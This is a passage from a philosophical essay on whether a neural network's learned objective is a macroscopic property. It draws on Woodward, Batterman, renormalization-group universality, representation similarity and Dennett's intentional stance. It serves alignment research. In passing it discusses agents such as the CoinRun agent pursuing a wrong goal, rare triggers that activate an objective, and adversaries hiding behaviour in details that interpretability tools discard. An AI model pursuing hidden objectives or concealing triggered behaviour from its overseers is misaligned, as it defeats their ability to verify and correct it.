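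Yablo proposed that mental states are related to brain states as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues against this, partly because specific versions of one property must exclude one another. A paint chip can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, but one system can realize the same state in two ways at once. For example, some networks that do modular addition probably combine the Clock and Pizza algorithms. This objection weakens the analogy more than it weakens proportionality, which requires only facts about what the effect depends on.

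Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, restates proportionality without the analogy. He treats causes as variables that an experimenter could set. $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention that changes $X$ would change $Y$. By this standard, both "scarlet or not" and "red or not" cause pecking, but "red or not" also accounts for what Sophie does with crimson chips. Woodward prefers it because, among true causal claims, he favors those that show more of what the effect depends on.

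Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that rules like this favour explanations so general that they are almost empty. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her brain. The variable "red target or tickling or stimulation" then covers more cases than "red target", but explains what happened less well. Woodward answers that an experimenter can vary these causes separately. A blindfold stops Sophie responding to red targets but not to tickling, and the combined variable hides this difference. His answer also applies to CoinRun. "Seeks the coin or the right-hand end" fits every training level, but the experimenters could move the coin without moving the end, so a good explanation has to treat them as two variables.

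### Fixing the objective and changing the weights

Woodward's main idea is conditional irrelevance. Let $X$ be a macroscopic variable, $Y$ the microscopic details and $E$ the effect we want to explain. Both $X$ and $Y$ make a difference to $E$ when considered on their own. The details are conditionally irrelevant if, once $X$ has the value $x$, changing them makes no further difference:

$$E(x,y)=E(x,y')\quad\text{for all } y,\,y' \text{ compatible with } x.$$

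If the chip is red, changing it from scarlet to crimson doesn't affect whether Sophie pecks. At a given temperature and volume, rearranging a gas's molecules almost never affects its pressure, though some very unusual arrangements would. Woodward therefore allows weaker versions of irrelevance, in which the details are irrelevant for nearly all their values, or within a large range that includes the likely ones. *Autonomy generalised* develops a similar account, in which higher-level facts can make some lower-level details irrelevant and leave others relevant.

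This is close to the condition that once we know a summary $g(\theta)$ of the objective, further detail about the weights adds nothing to predictions of behaviour, but Woodward's version also covers interventions. Two networks with the same objective may behave alike because they were trained on the same data, rather than because the objective makes the other details irrelevant. An experimenter can tell these possibilities apart by changing the weights while keeping the objective fixed.

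Woodward claims that higher-level explanations are no worse than complete lower-level ones when the details are conditionally irrelevant, but he doesn't claim that they are better. Franklin-Hall holds that, by the interventionist's own standard, lower-level explanations are always better because they include more of what the effect depends on. Woodward replies that an explanation must actually show this dependence, not just imply it. For example, Richard Feynman helped create the theory that governs electrons, but in the mid-1950s he said he didn't understand superconductivity, even though it presumably follows from that theory.

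Unlike in a superconductor, the lower-level calculation in a neural network is easy to carry out, and a computer does it each time the network runs. But each run gives the output for a single input and doesn't show which changes to the input or the weights would have changed that output. Finding those changes takes further work, even with every weight available.

Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) showed that whether one level excludes the other also depends on the facts. In their account, a property makes a difference to an effect if the effect occurs in the most similar situations where the property is present and doesn't occur in the most similar situations where it is absent. For Sophie, the relevant facts are what she learned and which chips are in the box.

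| What the pigeon pecks at | Chips in the box | Which property makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anything red | Scarlet, crimson, blue | Red, not scarlet |
| Anything red | Scarlet, blue | Both |
| Only scarlet | Scarlet, crimson, blue | Scarlet, not red |

In the first case, if the chip had not been scarlet, it might well have been crimson, and Sophie would still have pecked. So the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the opposite of what Kim's argument would lead us to expect.

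The exact weights of a network are like scarlet in that first case. Changing one slightly would normally leave the CoinRun agent running to the right, so their exact values don't make the difference to where it ends up. The serious alternative to explaining the agent's behavior by its objective is to explain it at an intermediate level, such as by the algorithm the network uses.

### How much of the dispute can experiments settle?

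If Woodward is right, whether an objective explains behaviour by itself is partly an empirical question. Researchers can collect networks that realize the same objective through different mechanisms, or edit one network in ways that preserve its objective, and then test whether the remaining differences affect behaviour.

If "seeks X" just means passing a certain set of tests, then all networks that seek X agree on those tests by definition. To avoid this circularity, researchers need to use one set of tests to identify the objective and another to look for disagreements between the networks.

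Whether an objective is autonomous also depends on the effect we want to explain. A perceptron's overlap with its teacher is enough to explain its error rate but not its individual errors. A preference for cats may explain a model's answers about animals but not the model's effect on other models trained on its output.

Woodward expects many good explanations to combine levels. He thinks neural details probably affect a lot of human behaviour even after we account for psychological facts, so an explanation with both would be better than one with psychology alone. Similarly, the best explanation of a network's behaviour might cite its objective and a few facts about its mechanism.

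His allowance for exceptions is riskier for networks than for gases. Nobody will ever encounter one of the exceptional arrangements of a gas, but people can search for the inputs on which two networks with the same apparent objective behave differently.

People have to decide which effects matter and which changes to the weights count as preserving the objective, because experiments can't settle those questions. A defender of the exclusion principle could also accept every experimental result and still insist that the weights do all the causing. That disagreement is about the meaning of "cause", and both sides would make the same predictions about the network.

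### Doubts about multiple realization

The argument so far rests on the assumption that different mechanisms realize the same state. Whether they do is an empirical question for each kind of state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the examples of memory, which probably has several kinds of realization, and water, which doesn't.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had exaggerated the variety of brain mechanisms behind the same mental state by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. If any rough similarity in behaviour counts as the same mental state, but every small anatomical difference counts as a different brain state, multiple realization will seem widespread. They maintained that neuroscientists can compare species successfully because brains share mechanisms at a suitable level of detail. Ken Aizawa disputed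 their account of how these comparisons work and denied that multiple realization would prevent them.

The same mismatch can arise with networks if we describe an objective in two words and a mechanism by its millions of weights. At the more abstract level of description that McCracken and colleagues use, the Clock and the Pizza are not distinct realizations.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter test. They require systems to be "differently the same", meaning that the systems perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and that these differences contribute to the shared function. Camera eyes and compound eyes pass, but two corkscrews that differ only in colour fail because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. In another case, scientists rewired the brains of young ferrets so that signals from the eyes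 went to the part that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but less well than normal ones, so Polger and Shapiro say this case also fails, because the different mechanism produced a different function.

By their test, networks that differ only in how their hidden units are numbered are like corkscrews that differ only in colour, and don't count as multiple realizations. McCoy's BERT networks resemble the ferrets, because at least some of their internal differences correspond to differences in how they handle unusual sentences. The Clock and the Pizza are a better candidate for true multiple realization, because both give perfect answers and the two algorithms are different ways of computing them.

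The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test probably excludes many cases of biological robustness, in which an organism maintains a function although its parts have changed. The ferrets failed the test because of a small loss of performance, even though it may matter more that they could see at all. The test would likewise exclude two agents that reliably pursue the same goal but differ slightly in skill.

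### Why the mechanism can still be worth studying

*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that even if a system's psychology is autonomous in Fodor's sense, it doesn't follow that researchers can understand it while ignoring the system's internals. The paper is about human cognition and what neural networks can teach us about it, but the reasoning also applies to the objectives of networks.

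A kind of state is ontologically autonomous if it isn't identical to any one kind of mechanism. It is methodologically autonomous if people can and should study it without studying its mechanisms. Multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy, but whether a mechanism helps us discover something depends on whether we can interpret it, not on how many other mechanisms could realize the same state.

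Their example is chess. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, an icon on a screen or a coconut in the sand, so its material and shape don't make it a pawn. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the plastic. But for someone who has to work out the rules by watching a game, the fact that the eight pieces in the front row look the same suggests that they all move in the same way, though another set might not offer this clue. People who study learned objectives are in this observer's position, because nobody wrote the objectives down.

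McGrath and Russin use the distinction against both sides of the older debate. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic systems that psychologists already described, and that psychologists therefore had little to learn from them. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can still be informative. If a language model turns out to implement grammatical structure, the details may show what kind of structure it is, and whether the model could learn it from data or needed it built in. On the other side, Bechtel and Mundale argued that mental states are not multiply realized, because studying brains has helped psychology. That doesn't follow either, since studying brains can help psychology even if mental states are multiply realized.

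Breaking the link doesn't prove that researchers have to look inside, and McGrath and Russin acknowledge that there may be other reasons to work only from the top down. They also say that top-down approaches might fail. AI researchers made more progress by training large networks than by programming their own theories of thought, which may mean that those theories are too simple for what minds do. McGrath and Russin consider this speculative, because a theory too simple to build a working system from may still explain one well.

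## When do microscopic details stop mattering, and do networks meet the conditions?

Kim's challenge was to explain why systems with very different mechanisms should obey one law. For certain materials, physicists can explain this with a calculation that separates the microscopic details that affect large-scale behaviour from those that don't. Robert Batterman has proposed that such calculations also explain multiple realizability. If networks resemble those materials closely enough, theorists might be able to derive that a learned objective is macroscopic, rather than infer it from tests on a sample of networks.

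### Why different fluids behave alike

Below 647 K, water can exist as liquid and vapour side by side. As the temperature rises, the two become more alike, and at this critical temperature the difference between them disappears. In carbon dioxide this happens at 304 K. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, the difference in density between liquid and vapour, $\Psi$, follows a power law:

$$\Psi\propto\varepsilon^{\beta},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{T_c-T}{T_c}.$$

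The exponent $\beta$ is nearly the same for fluids made of different molecules. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) recounts that E. A. Guggenheim plotted data for eight fluids in 1945, with each fluid's temperature and density measured relative to its critical values, and the points fell on a single curve. Carbon dioxide and xenon both have an exponent of about 0.35, so getting ten times closer to the critical temperature shrinks the density difference by a factor of 2.2. Magnets obey the same law, with magnetization in place of the density difference. In the 1971 figures that Batterman uses, the three-dimensional Ising model has an exponent of 0.315, which he counts as equal to the fluids' exponent within experimental error. The two-dimensional Ising model, however, has an exponent of 1/8.

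Physicists call this agreement universality, and systems with the same exponents form a universality class. Deriving the exponent separately for each substance would not explain why the substances agree. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, imagines a traveller who finds that in every house of a foreign country, the youngest child sleeps with its head lower than its feet. One family explains that this will make the child taller, another that it keeps the child's head cool. Even after every family has answered, the traveller doesn't know why they all do it. Similarly, we could trace the weights of fifty networks that all seek X and still not know why they all seek it.

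Physicists explain the agreement with the renormalization group. In Kadanoff's version, we divide a lattice of spins into blocks of nine and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of its members do. We then shrink the new lattice to the old spacing and work out how strongly the block spins must interact to behave like the original system at large scales. Repeating these steps produces a series of increasingly coarse descriptions of the same system.

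If we apply the procedure to two magnets that differ in some detail, the difference is relevant if it grows from round to round and irrelevant if it shrinks. A magnet slightly above its critical temperature looks further above it after each round, so distance from the critical temperature is relevant. Whether spins interact only with their nearest neighbours, or also with the next nearest, is irrelevant. If two magnets differ only in this way and each is exactly at its own critical temperature, their descriptions approach the same fixed point, a description that further rounds leave unchanged. All systems that approach this fixed point have the same exponents. The fixed point depends on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the order parameter, for example whether the spins can point only up and down or in any direction.

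A detail is irrelevant only to a particular large-scale behaviour, and it can still have other effects. For instance, the range of the interaction changes the critical temperature but not the exponent.

### What does the explaining?

Philosophers disagree about which part of this account explains the shared behaviour. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a very simple model can explain how real systems behave even if it looks nothing like them. In their view, the explanation comes from showing that the details that distinguish the systems make no difference. Their main example, which *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes in detail, is a model in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. No real fluid is built like this, yet the model reproduces how the flow through a pipe varies from the centre to the walls.

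The model and real fluids share locality, conservation and symmetry. Batterman and Rice think that pointing to these common features is not enough, because a full explanation also has to show why they are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share them. They believe the renormalization group can show all this.

Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, makes three objections. First, if a model explains a fluid because both belong to one universality class, then the fluid should equally explain the model, and scientists don't accept explanations in that direction. Second, approaching the same fixed point is itself a common feature, so the account is a version of the view it was meant to replace. Third, an explanation that cites a symmetry isn't incomplete just because someone can ask why the symmetry holds.

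*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems. They don't claim that the model explains any one fluid, so the question of which explains the other doesn't arise. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, sides with Lange and argues that these explanations work by identifying common features. Batterman answers that we need to know why those features matter. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that the renormalization group can't answer Batterman and Rice's three questions by itself.

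Lange seems right that a shared fixed point is a common feature. But to predict how the next system will behave, we need to show that the remaining differences between systems don't matter, whatever we call that demonstration. Saying that two networks both seek X identifies a common feature without showing this.

Franklin questions whether physicists have given this demonstration. He argues that block-spin calculations assume universality instead of explaining it, because physicists carry them out for one representative model of each class, not for each real fluid and magnet. He prefers an approach that starts from a general formula for the energy in terms of the order parameter, adds terms for the details, and shows that these terms fade near the critical point. Batterman replies that this approach is the one that assumes universality, because the general formula already leaves out the microscopic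 details. Franklin concedes that in practice nobody can write down the terms that distinguish, say, one fluid from another.

If the link between abstract theory and real substances is incomplete even for fluids, we should expect the link between theory and real networks to be less complete. Solving a toy model of learning doesn't show that a language model belongs to the same class.

In a later paper, *Universality Reduced*, Franklin (2019) explains why the method works, starting from the molecules. At the critical point, turning liquid into vapour takes no energy and the fluid is extremely compressible, so bubbles can grow to any size, which turns some clear fluids milky. With bubbles of every size, the fluid looks much the same at different magnifications. The method depends on this similarity, and its predictions go wrong without it. Networks would need some condition of their own that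 plays the same role.

### The simplest case of fading detail

The central limit theorem is a purely mathematical example of how details stop mattering. An exponential distribution with mean 1, which often describes waiting times, produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones. Its skewness, the standard measure of lopsidedness, is 2. We can add two independent draws and divide by $\sqrt2$, then combine two such results in the same way, and repeat. Each round is a kind of block averaging.

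We can describe the shape of a distribution by a series of numbers called cumulants. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is related to how heavy the tails are. Each round changes the $k$-th cumulant $\kappa_k$ by a fixed factor:

$$\kappa_k\;\to\;2^{\,1-k/2}\,\kappa_k .$$

The mean grows by a factor of 1.41, the variance stays the same, the third cumulant falls to 71% and the fourth to half. In the language of the renormalization group, the mean is relevant, while all the cumulants above the second are irrelevant. If we subtract the mean at the start, the distribution approaches a fixed point, the normal distribution, which has no cumulants above the second. For a sum of $n$ exponential variables the skewness is

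$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n},$$

or 0.2 for $n=100$ and 0.02 for $n=10{,}000$. Someone who sees only the sum can hardly tell what kind of numbers went into it.

But this holds only for typical values of the sum. The table shows the true probability that the average of 100 exponential variables exceeds a given value, alongside the normal approximation.

| Average exceeds | True probability | Normal approximation | True value is larger by |
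|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15.8% | 15.9% | no more than rounding |
| 1.3 | 0.28% | 0.13% | a factor of 2 |
| 1.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | a factor of 20 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | a factor of 240 million |

Adding more variables makes the normal approximation in the last row worse. The true probability that the average exceeds 2 falls roughly as $e^{-0.31n}$, while the approximation falls as $e^{-0.5n}$, so the ratio of the first to the second grows exponentially. The 0.31 depends on the full shape of the exponential distribution, including all the cumulants that seemed to become negligible.

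Suppose instead that each number is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean and variance are both 1, as before, and the average of 100 such numbers again follows nearly the same bell curve around 1, but this average can never exceed 2. Two systems can therefore agree in their typical behaviour and still differ in whether a rare event is possible. If an objective affects behaviour only when a rare trigger appears, its effect would be a rare event of this kind.

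### When averaging fails

The theorem doesn't require the variables to be identical, but no single variable can dominate the sum. Suppose that 10,000 units each contribute $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and one more unit contributes $+300$ or $-300$. The small contributions typically add up to about 100 in either direction, so that one large unit determines the sign of the total 99.9% of the time.

Strong dependence is another way for averaging to fail. If every pair of variables has correlation $\rho$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance

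$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.01, the average of a million of them varies about as much as the average of 100 independent ones, and adding more hardly reduces the variation. Local dependence, in which each variable is correlated with just a few others, usually doesn't cause this problem.

Heavy tails can have a similar effect. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but extreme values are so common that its variance is infinite. The average of any number of independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them. The average of a million therefore has a 6% chance of lying more than 10 units from the centre, the same as a single variable.

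A simple large-scale law can still exist despite these failures. In a magnet at its critical point, distant spins are correlated and the ordinary central limit theorem fails, but the magnet still belongs to a universality class, with a different fixed point. The Cauchy distribution is also a fixed point of averaging. When the usual conditions fail, theorists can't assume a bell curve and have to find the right fixed point, if there is one.

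### Untrained and trained networks

A wide network with random weights meets the conditions of the theorem well. With one hidden layer of $n$ units, its output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

If the weights of different units are independent and the $v_j$ have mean zero and variance one, then for any input the output is a sum of $n$ independent terms. In a very wide network, it no longer matters whether the $v_j$ came from a bell curve or from coin flips. The distribution of outputs depends only on the kernel

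$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big],$$

which measures how similarly the untrained network treats two inputs. This is real universality, but the network hasn't learned anything yet, so it has no learned objective.

Training changes the weights of all the units in response to the same examples, so the units are no longer independent. In the lazy regime, where the hidden features barely change, a second kernel still determines how the output changes during training. Networks that learn their own features are much harder to describe with a kernel.

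Averaging can still work in trained networks, because the independence can come from the data. When a student learns by the Hebb rule, its weights are a sum over independent training examples, so its overlap with the teacher varies little between runs. The results on seeds also fit the idea that most details fade while a few grow. In the two-teacher example, a tiny difference between the student's overlaps with the teachers grew during training until it determined the student's objective. By analogy with the renormalization group, that difference was relevant, and nearly everything else about the starting weights was irrelevant. So even if networks have universality, their objectives could still depend on some small details.

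### A limit on what discarded detail can do

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose adapting the renormalization group to trained networks. They want tools that describe a network at an adjustable level of detail and guarantee a limit on how much the omitted detail can affect its behaviour. Existing tools offer something like adjustable detail, but without such a guarantee. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a network's activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. When researchers give it room for more features, a general "scientist" feature may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

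The property that Greenspan and colleagues want is separation of scales. Let $g$ be the coarse description, $r$ the discarded detail and $X$ some behaviour that matters for safety. Separation of scales then requires

$$|X(g,r)-X(g,r')|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all allowed } r,\,r'.$$

This is conditional irrelevance with a margin of error. If it held for a description of a network's objective, the remaining detail could not change the behaviour by more than $\varepsilon$, even if an adversary had hidden something in it.

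The limit's usefulness depends on its size and what it covers. If $X$ is the probability of a disastrous action, $\varepsilon=0.001$ doesn't distinguish a network that never takes the action from one that takes it once in a thousand uses. A limit that holds only on average over inputs is weaker still. Greenspan and colleagues would like a strict limit on everything discarded, but they consider a probabilistic version more achievable.

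They don't claim to have either for a realistic network. They expect rigorous separation of scales in toy models and under restricted conditions, and hope to build up from there. They also doubt that all of the physics will carry over. Even a coarse description of a network may require many variables, and there is "no fundamental reason" why the space of possible network theories should contain fixed points.

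One obstacle is that networks have no obvious equivalent of length. In a magnet, neighbouring spins form a block, and "coarser" means "over longer distances". In a language model, scale could mean the length of a passage, since topic and tone change slowly while grammar changes from word to word, or it could mean the size of a kernel's components. Greenspan and colleagues consider diffusion image generators the clearest case. These add noise to a picture until only its broad composition remains, then learn to reverse the process, so the noise level acts as the scale. But this scale orders the details of pictures, and nobody has shown that a goal would survive at its coarse end.

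A poor choice of scale could discard exactly the detail that determines the objective. Suppose that $u$ represents the direction to the coin in CoinRun and $v$ the direction to the end of the level, and that an agent moves according to

$$au+bv=\frac{a+b}{2}(u+v)+\frac{a-b}{2}(u-v).$$

In training the coin is always at the end of the level, so $u=v$ and the last term is zero. A common way to simplify a network is to drop the directions that vary least across its inputs. This would drop $u-v$, which doesn't vary at all on the training levels. The simplified description would still predict every move in training. But when the coin is placed elsewhere, the agent's objective depends on whether $a$ or $b$ is larger, and the simplification has removed the difference between them.

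Greenspan and colleagues' framework allows for this in principle, because they define relevance relative to a chosen class of behaviours, and a feature that is irrelevant to one class can be relevant to another. Researchers could therefore include levels with moved coins when deciding what to keep, but only if they thought of moving the coin. To check a proposed simplification, Greenspan and colleagues suggest perturbing only the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring whether the chosen behaviours change. A change would show that the simplification fails. If nothing changes, the result covers only the behaviours and perturbations the researchers tried.

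### Units that are not interchangeable

Li (2022), in *Complexity from Adaptive-Symmetries Breaking*, gives a more basic reason to doubt that methods developed for magnets will carry over to neural networks. We can predict how a magnet behaves, despite its enormous number of atoms, because atoms in different places behave alike and one average can stand for all of them. In living things, the units differ, interact across several levels of organization, and respond to feedback related to a goal, so a small change at one level can affect all the others. Li concludes that we can't discard the complicated interactions between units in such systems as irrelevant fluctuations, and treats neural networks as systems of this type.

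A physicist computes a magnetization as a summary, whereas on Li's account a living system computes its own coarse variables to represent regularities in its environment. A learned objective might be a variable of this second type. If so, the network would use it in its own computation, and a researcher would have to find it in the network rather than construct it by averaging.

The argument is weaker than it first appears. Differences between units don't by themselves prevent averaging, because the central limit theorem still applies if no unit dominates and the units depend only weakly on each other. The claim that small changes spread across levels is more serious, but Li supports it mainly with examples from biology. In many trained networks, small changes to individual weights have little effect. Researchers can measure how far a change spreads in each network.

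Li also develops a coarse theory. He describes a network's output as a sum over all the paths that lead from its inputs through one unit in each layer. At the start of training, each path is equally likely to contribute positively or negatively, and training gradually breaks this symmetry. From this he derives conditions under which a sufficiently large network can reach zero training error, and he compares the theory with a 12-layer image classifier that has about ten million weights. So Li finds a large-scale regularity in training even though he stresses the differences between units, but it concerns whether training succeeds, and networks with many different objectives can succeed equally well.

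### Do similar representations mean similar objectives?

Simon and colleagues describe similarities between the representations of different networks, meaning the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside them. These similarities are the best-known evidence for something like universality in real networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the bolder proposal that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on a shared statistical model of the world.

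To test this, researchers need to compare two networks whose units don't correspond to one another. One common measure arranges each network's activity in a table, $X$ or $Y$, with a row for each input and with the average of each column subtracted. It then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables match after rotation and rescaling. Another approach finds the ten inputs that each network represents as most similar to a given input and counts how many appear on both lists.

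Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that whether representations appear to converge depends on the similarity measure. For example, suppose two networks process 500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs. Both place cats at $+10$ and dogs at $-10$ along one axis. Along a second axis, each network scatters the pictures at random with variance 1, independently of the other network. Their CKA score is above 0.999, because the large gap between cats and dogs dominates it. But a picture's ten nearest neighbors in one network overlap with its ten nearest in the other by only about 2%, which is what chance would produce among the 499 other pictures of the same animal. The two representations share only the separation between cats and dogs, so whether we call them similar depends on which scale we care about.

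Even a perfect match in representations wouldn't show that networks share an objective. In the two-teacher example, suppose every network has a hidden layer containing exactly $u=T_1\cdot x$ and $v=T_2\cdot x$. One network outputs the sign of $u$ and another the sign of $v$. Their hidden layers are identical on every input, but their answers differ wherever the teachers conflict. The objective lies in how the network uses the representation, which these measures don't capture.

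Some changes to a preference may not affect the scores at all. One example is a fixed vector added to the activations, like the one that Blank and colleagues linked to a love of cats. If the vector is the same for every input, the differences between inputs stay exactly as they were:

$$(h_i+c)-(h_j+c)=h_i-h_j .$$

Measures that use distances between inputs, or that subtract the average as CKA does, would show a perfect match at the layer where we added the vector. Later layers could differ, and the model could now prefer cats.

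Representations do constrain objectives, since an agent can't pursue something it can't detect. Trinh and Nguyen's evidence that the CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin helps explain why it ignored the coin. If large networks come to represent the same things, they may also have the same set of possible objectives. Different runs could still produce networks that pursue different objectives from that set, just as McCoy's copies of BERT handled unusual sentences differently despite starting from the same pretrained features.

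## Is an objective a pattern in behaviour rather than a state inside the network?

Two networks can have identical hidden layers and still pursue different objectives, because they use the same information differently. The objective may therefore not be a part of the network at all. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do, and that the brain need not contain a separate structure for each.

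Dennett describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without studying its electronics. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Moving from the physical stance to the intentional one makes prediction much easier but less reliable. "The agent is heading right" is a prediction about the CoinRun agent from the intentional stance.

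### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a picture of 900 black or white dots to explain when a pattern is really there. The picture shows five black bars, but some of the dots have the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Someone who notices the bars can instead send a short rule and a list of exceptions. If a fraction $n$ of the dots is wrong, the list takes about

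$$900\,\big[-n\log_2 n-(1-n)\log_2(1-n)\big]\ \text{bits}.$$

Listing the dots that the rule gets wrong takes 73 bits when 1% of the 900 dots are wrong and 730 bits when a quarter are. When half are wrong, the list takes 900 bits, as many as the dots themselves, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the data themselves, whether or not anyone has found that description.

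A rough description is often enough, for example that the picture shows bars with a quarter of the dots wrong. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. One uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and expects few. Both can get rich, and which pattern is more useful depends on how much money errors lose and how much work the calculations take.

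This standard is weaker than requiring that, once we know a network's objective, knowing more about its weights would not improve our predictions. Dennett accepts that a complete description of the brain would predict some of what the intentional stance treats as noise. A learned objective could likewise be a real pattern even though we would need the weights to predict when the network will depart from it.

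### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise, it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

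Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears every four ticks, shifted diagonally. Another pattern, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who knows these objects can predict much of what will happen without calculating the state of each cell, though stray cells sometimes break an object and spoil the prediction.

Gliders and eaters can also serve as parts of a computer. By one estimate, a self-reproducing pattern that contains a general-purpose computer would take up about $10^{13}$ cells. Such a computer could play chess. Someone who knows that it is playing chess, and which streams of gliders stand for which moves, can predict the next stream by working out a good move for White. Without the idea of chess, they would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

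The person who predicts the move doesn't need to know whether any group of cells stands for the goal of winning. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a similar example from machine learning. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well without the program's usual search through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but it is easy to say that the network wants to win. If the network performs no search internally either, it has no mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but "wants to win at Go" would still be a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

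Mice may be a biological example. Rajcic and Søgaard describe research in which a mouse's brain activity tracked its progress through a task, and they conclude that mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

### The realist's objection

Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. In his view, the brain contains the pattern in a clean form, and slips and distractions add noise to the behaviour we observe. Without such structures, he thought, it would be hard to explain why attributing beliefs to people predicts their behaviour so well. A realist about learned objectives could similarly argue that it is hard to explain why the CoinRun agent runs right in thousands of different levels unless something inside it represents that direction.

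Dennett answers that many small processes can produce an orderly pattern that none of them contains. He illustrates this with a second way to draw the bars. Black dots are scattered at random, most densely around five positions. A program then repeatedly picks a narrow vertical window three dots high and gives all its dots the majority colour. This produces bars with fairly sharp edges, although no instruction specifies a bar. Selection can also produce such order, as in birds' wings, which follow the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

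Dennett thinks the pattern can still have causal effects. A "Free Lunch" sign will attract more people to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what the sign means than from the colour of its letters.

Dennett's answer fits neural networks well, since training selects them by their behaviour. But he admits that the two kinds of bars differ on close inspection. When the program prints the bars directly, their edges almost always fall at exact multiples of ten dots, while the voting process sometimes puts an edge one dot off. He thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference, but the corresponding difference in a network could matter a great deal. An agent with an internal variable for "right" and one that goes right because of many small reactions to familiar scenery would behave the same way during training. In unfamiliar levels, the first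 would probably keep going right, but the second might stop when the scenery changes.

### Agent or device?

Several researchers have turned Dennett's ideas into measurements. Orseau and colleagues ask whether a system is better explained as an agent with a goal or as a device without one, the same comparison as in Langosco and colleagues' test for a wrong goal. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

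$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the average probabilities of the observed actions under the agent and device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues try this on an object that moves in a grid with four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the object heads for one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. Described as a device, its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it determine each move. There are more than $10^{14}$ such devices, even before allowing for mistakes.

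Suppose the object moves ten steps in a straight line towards a balloon, and each step is the only best move. Averaged over all possible error rates, the goal of reaching that balloon gives these moves a probability of 1/11. With four equally likely goals, $M_g$ is about 1/44, because the other three goals add almost nothing. If all ten moves occur in the same context, the device formula gives them a probability of 1/286. The probability that the object is an agent is then about 87%.

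If the list contained 100 possible goals instead of four, with none of the new ones on the object's path, $M_g$ would fall to about 1/1,100. The probability that the object is an agent would drop to about 20%, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition depends on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether this kind of test can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

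### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does. A rock blocking a pipe is perfectly placed to stop the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse that stands on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

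$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, an agent that wants cheese will start choosing left.

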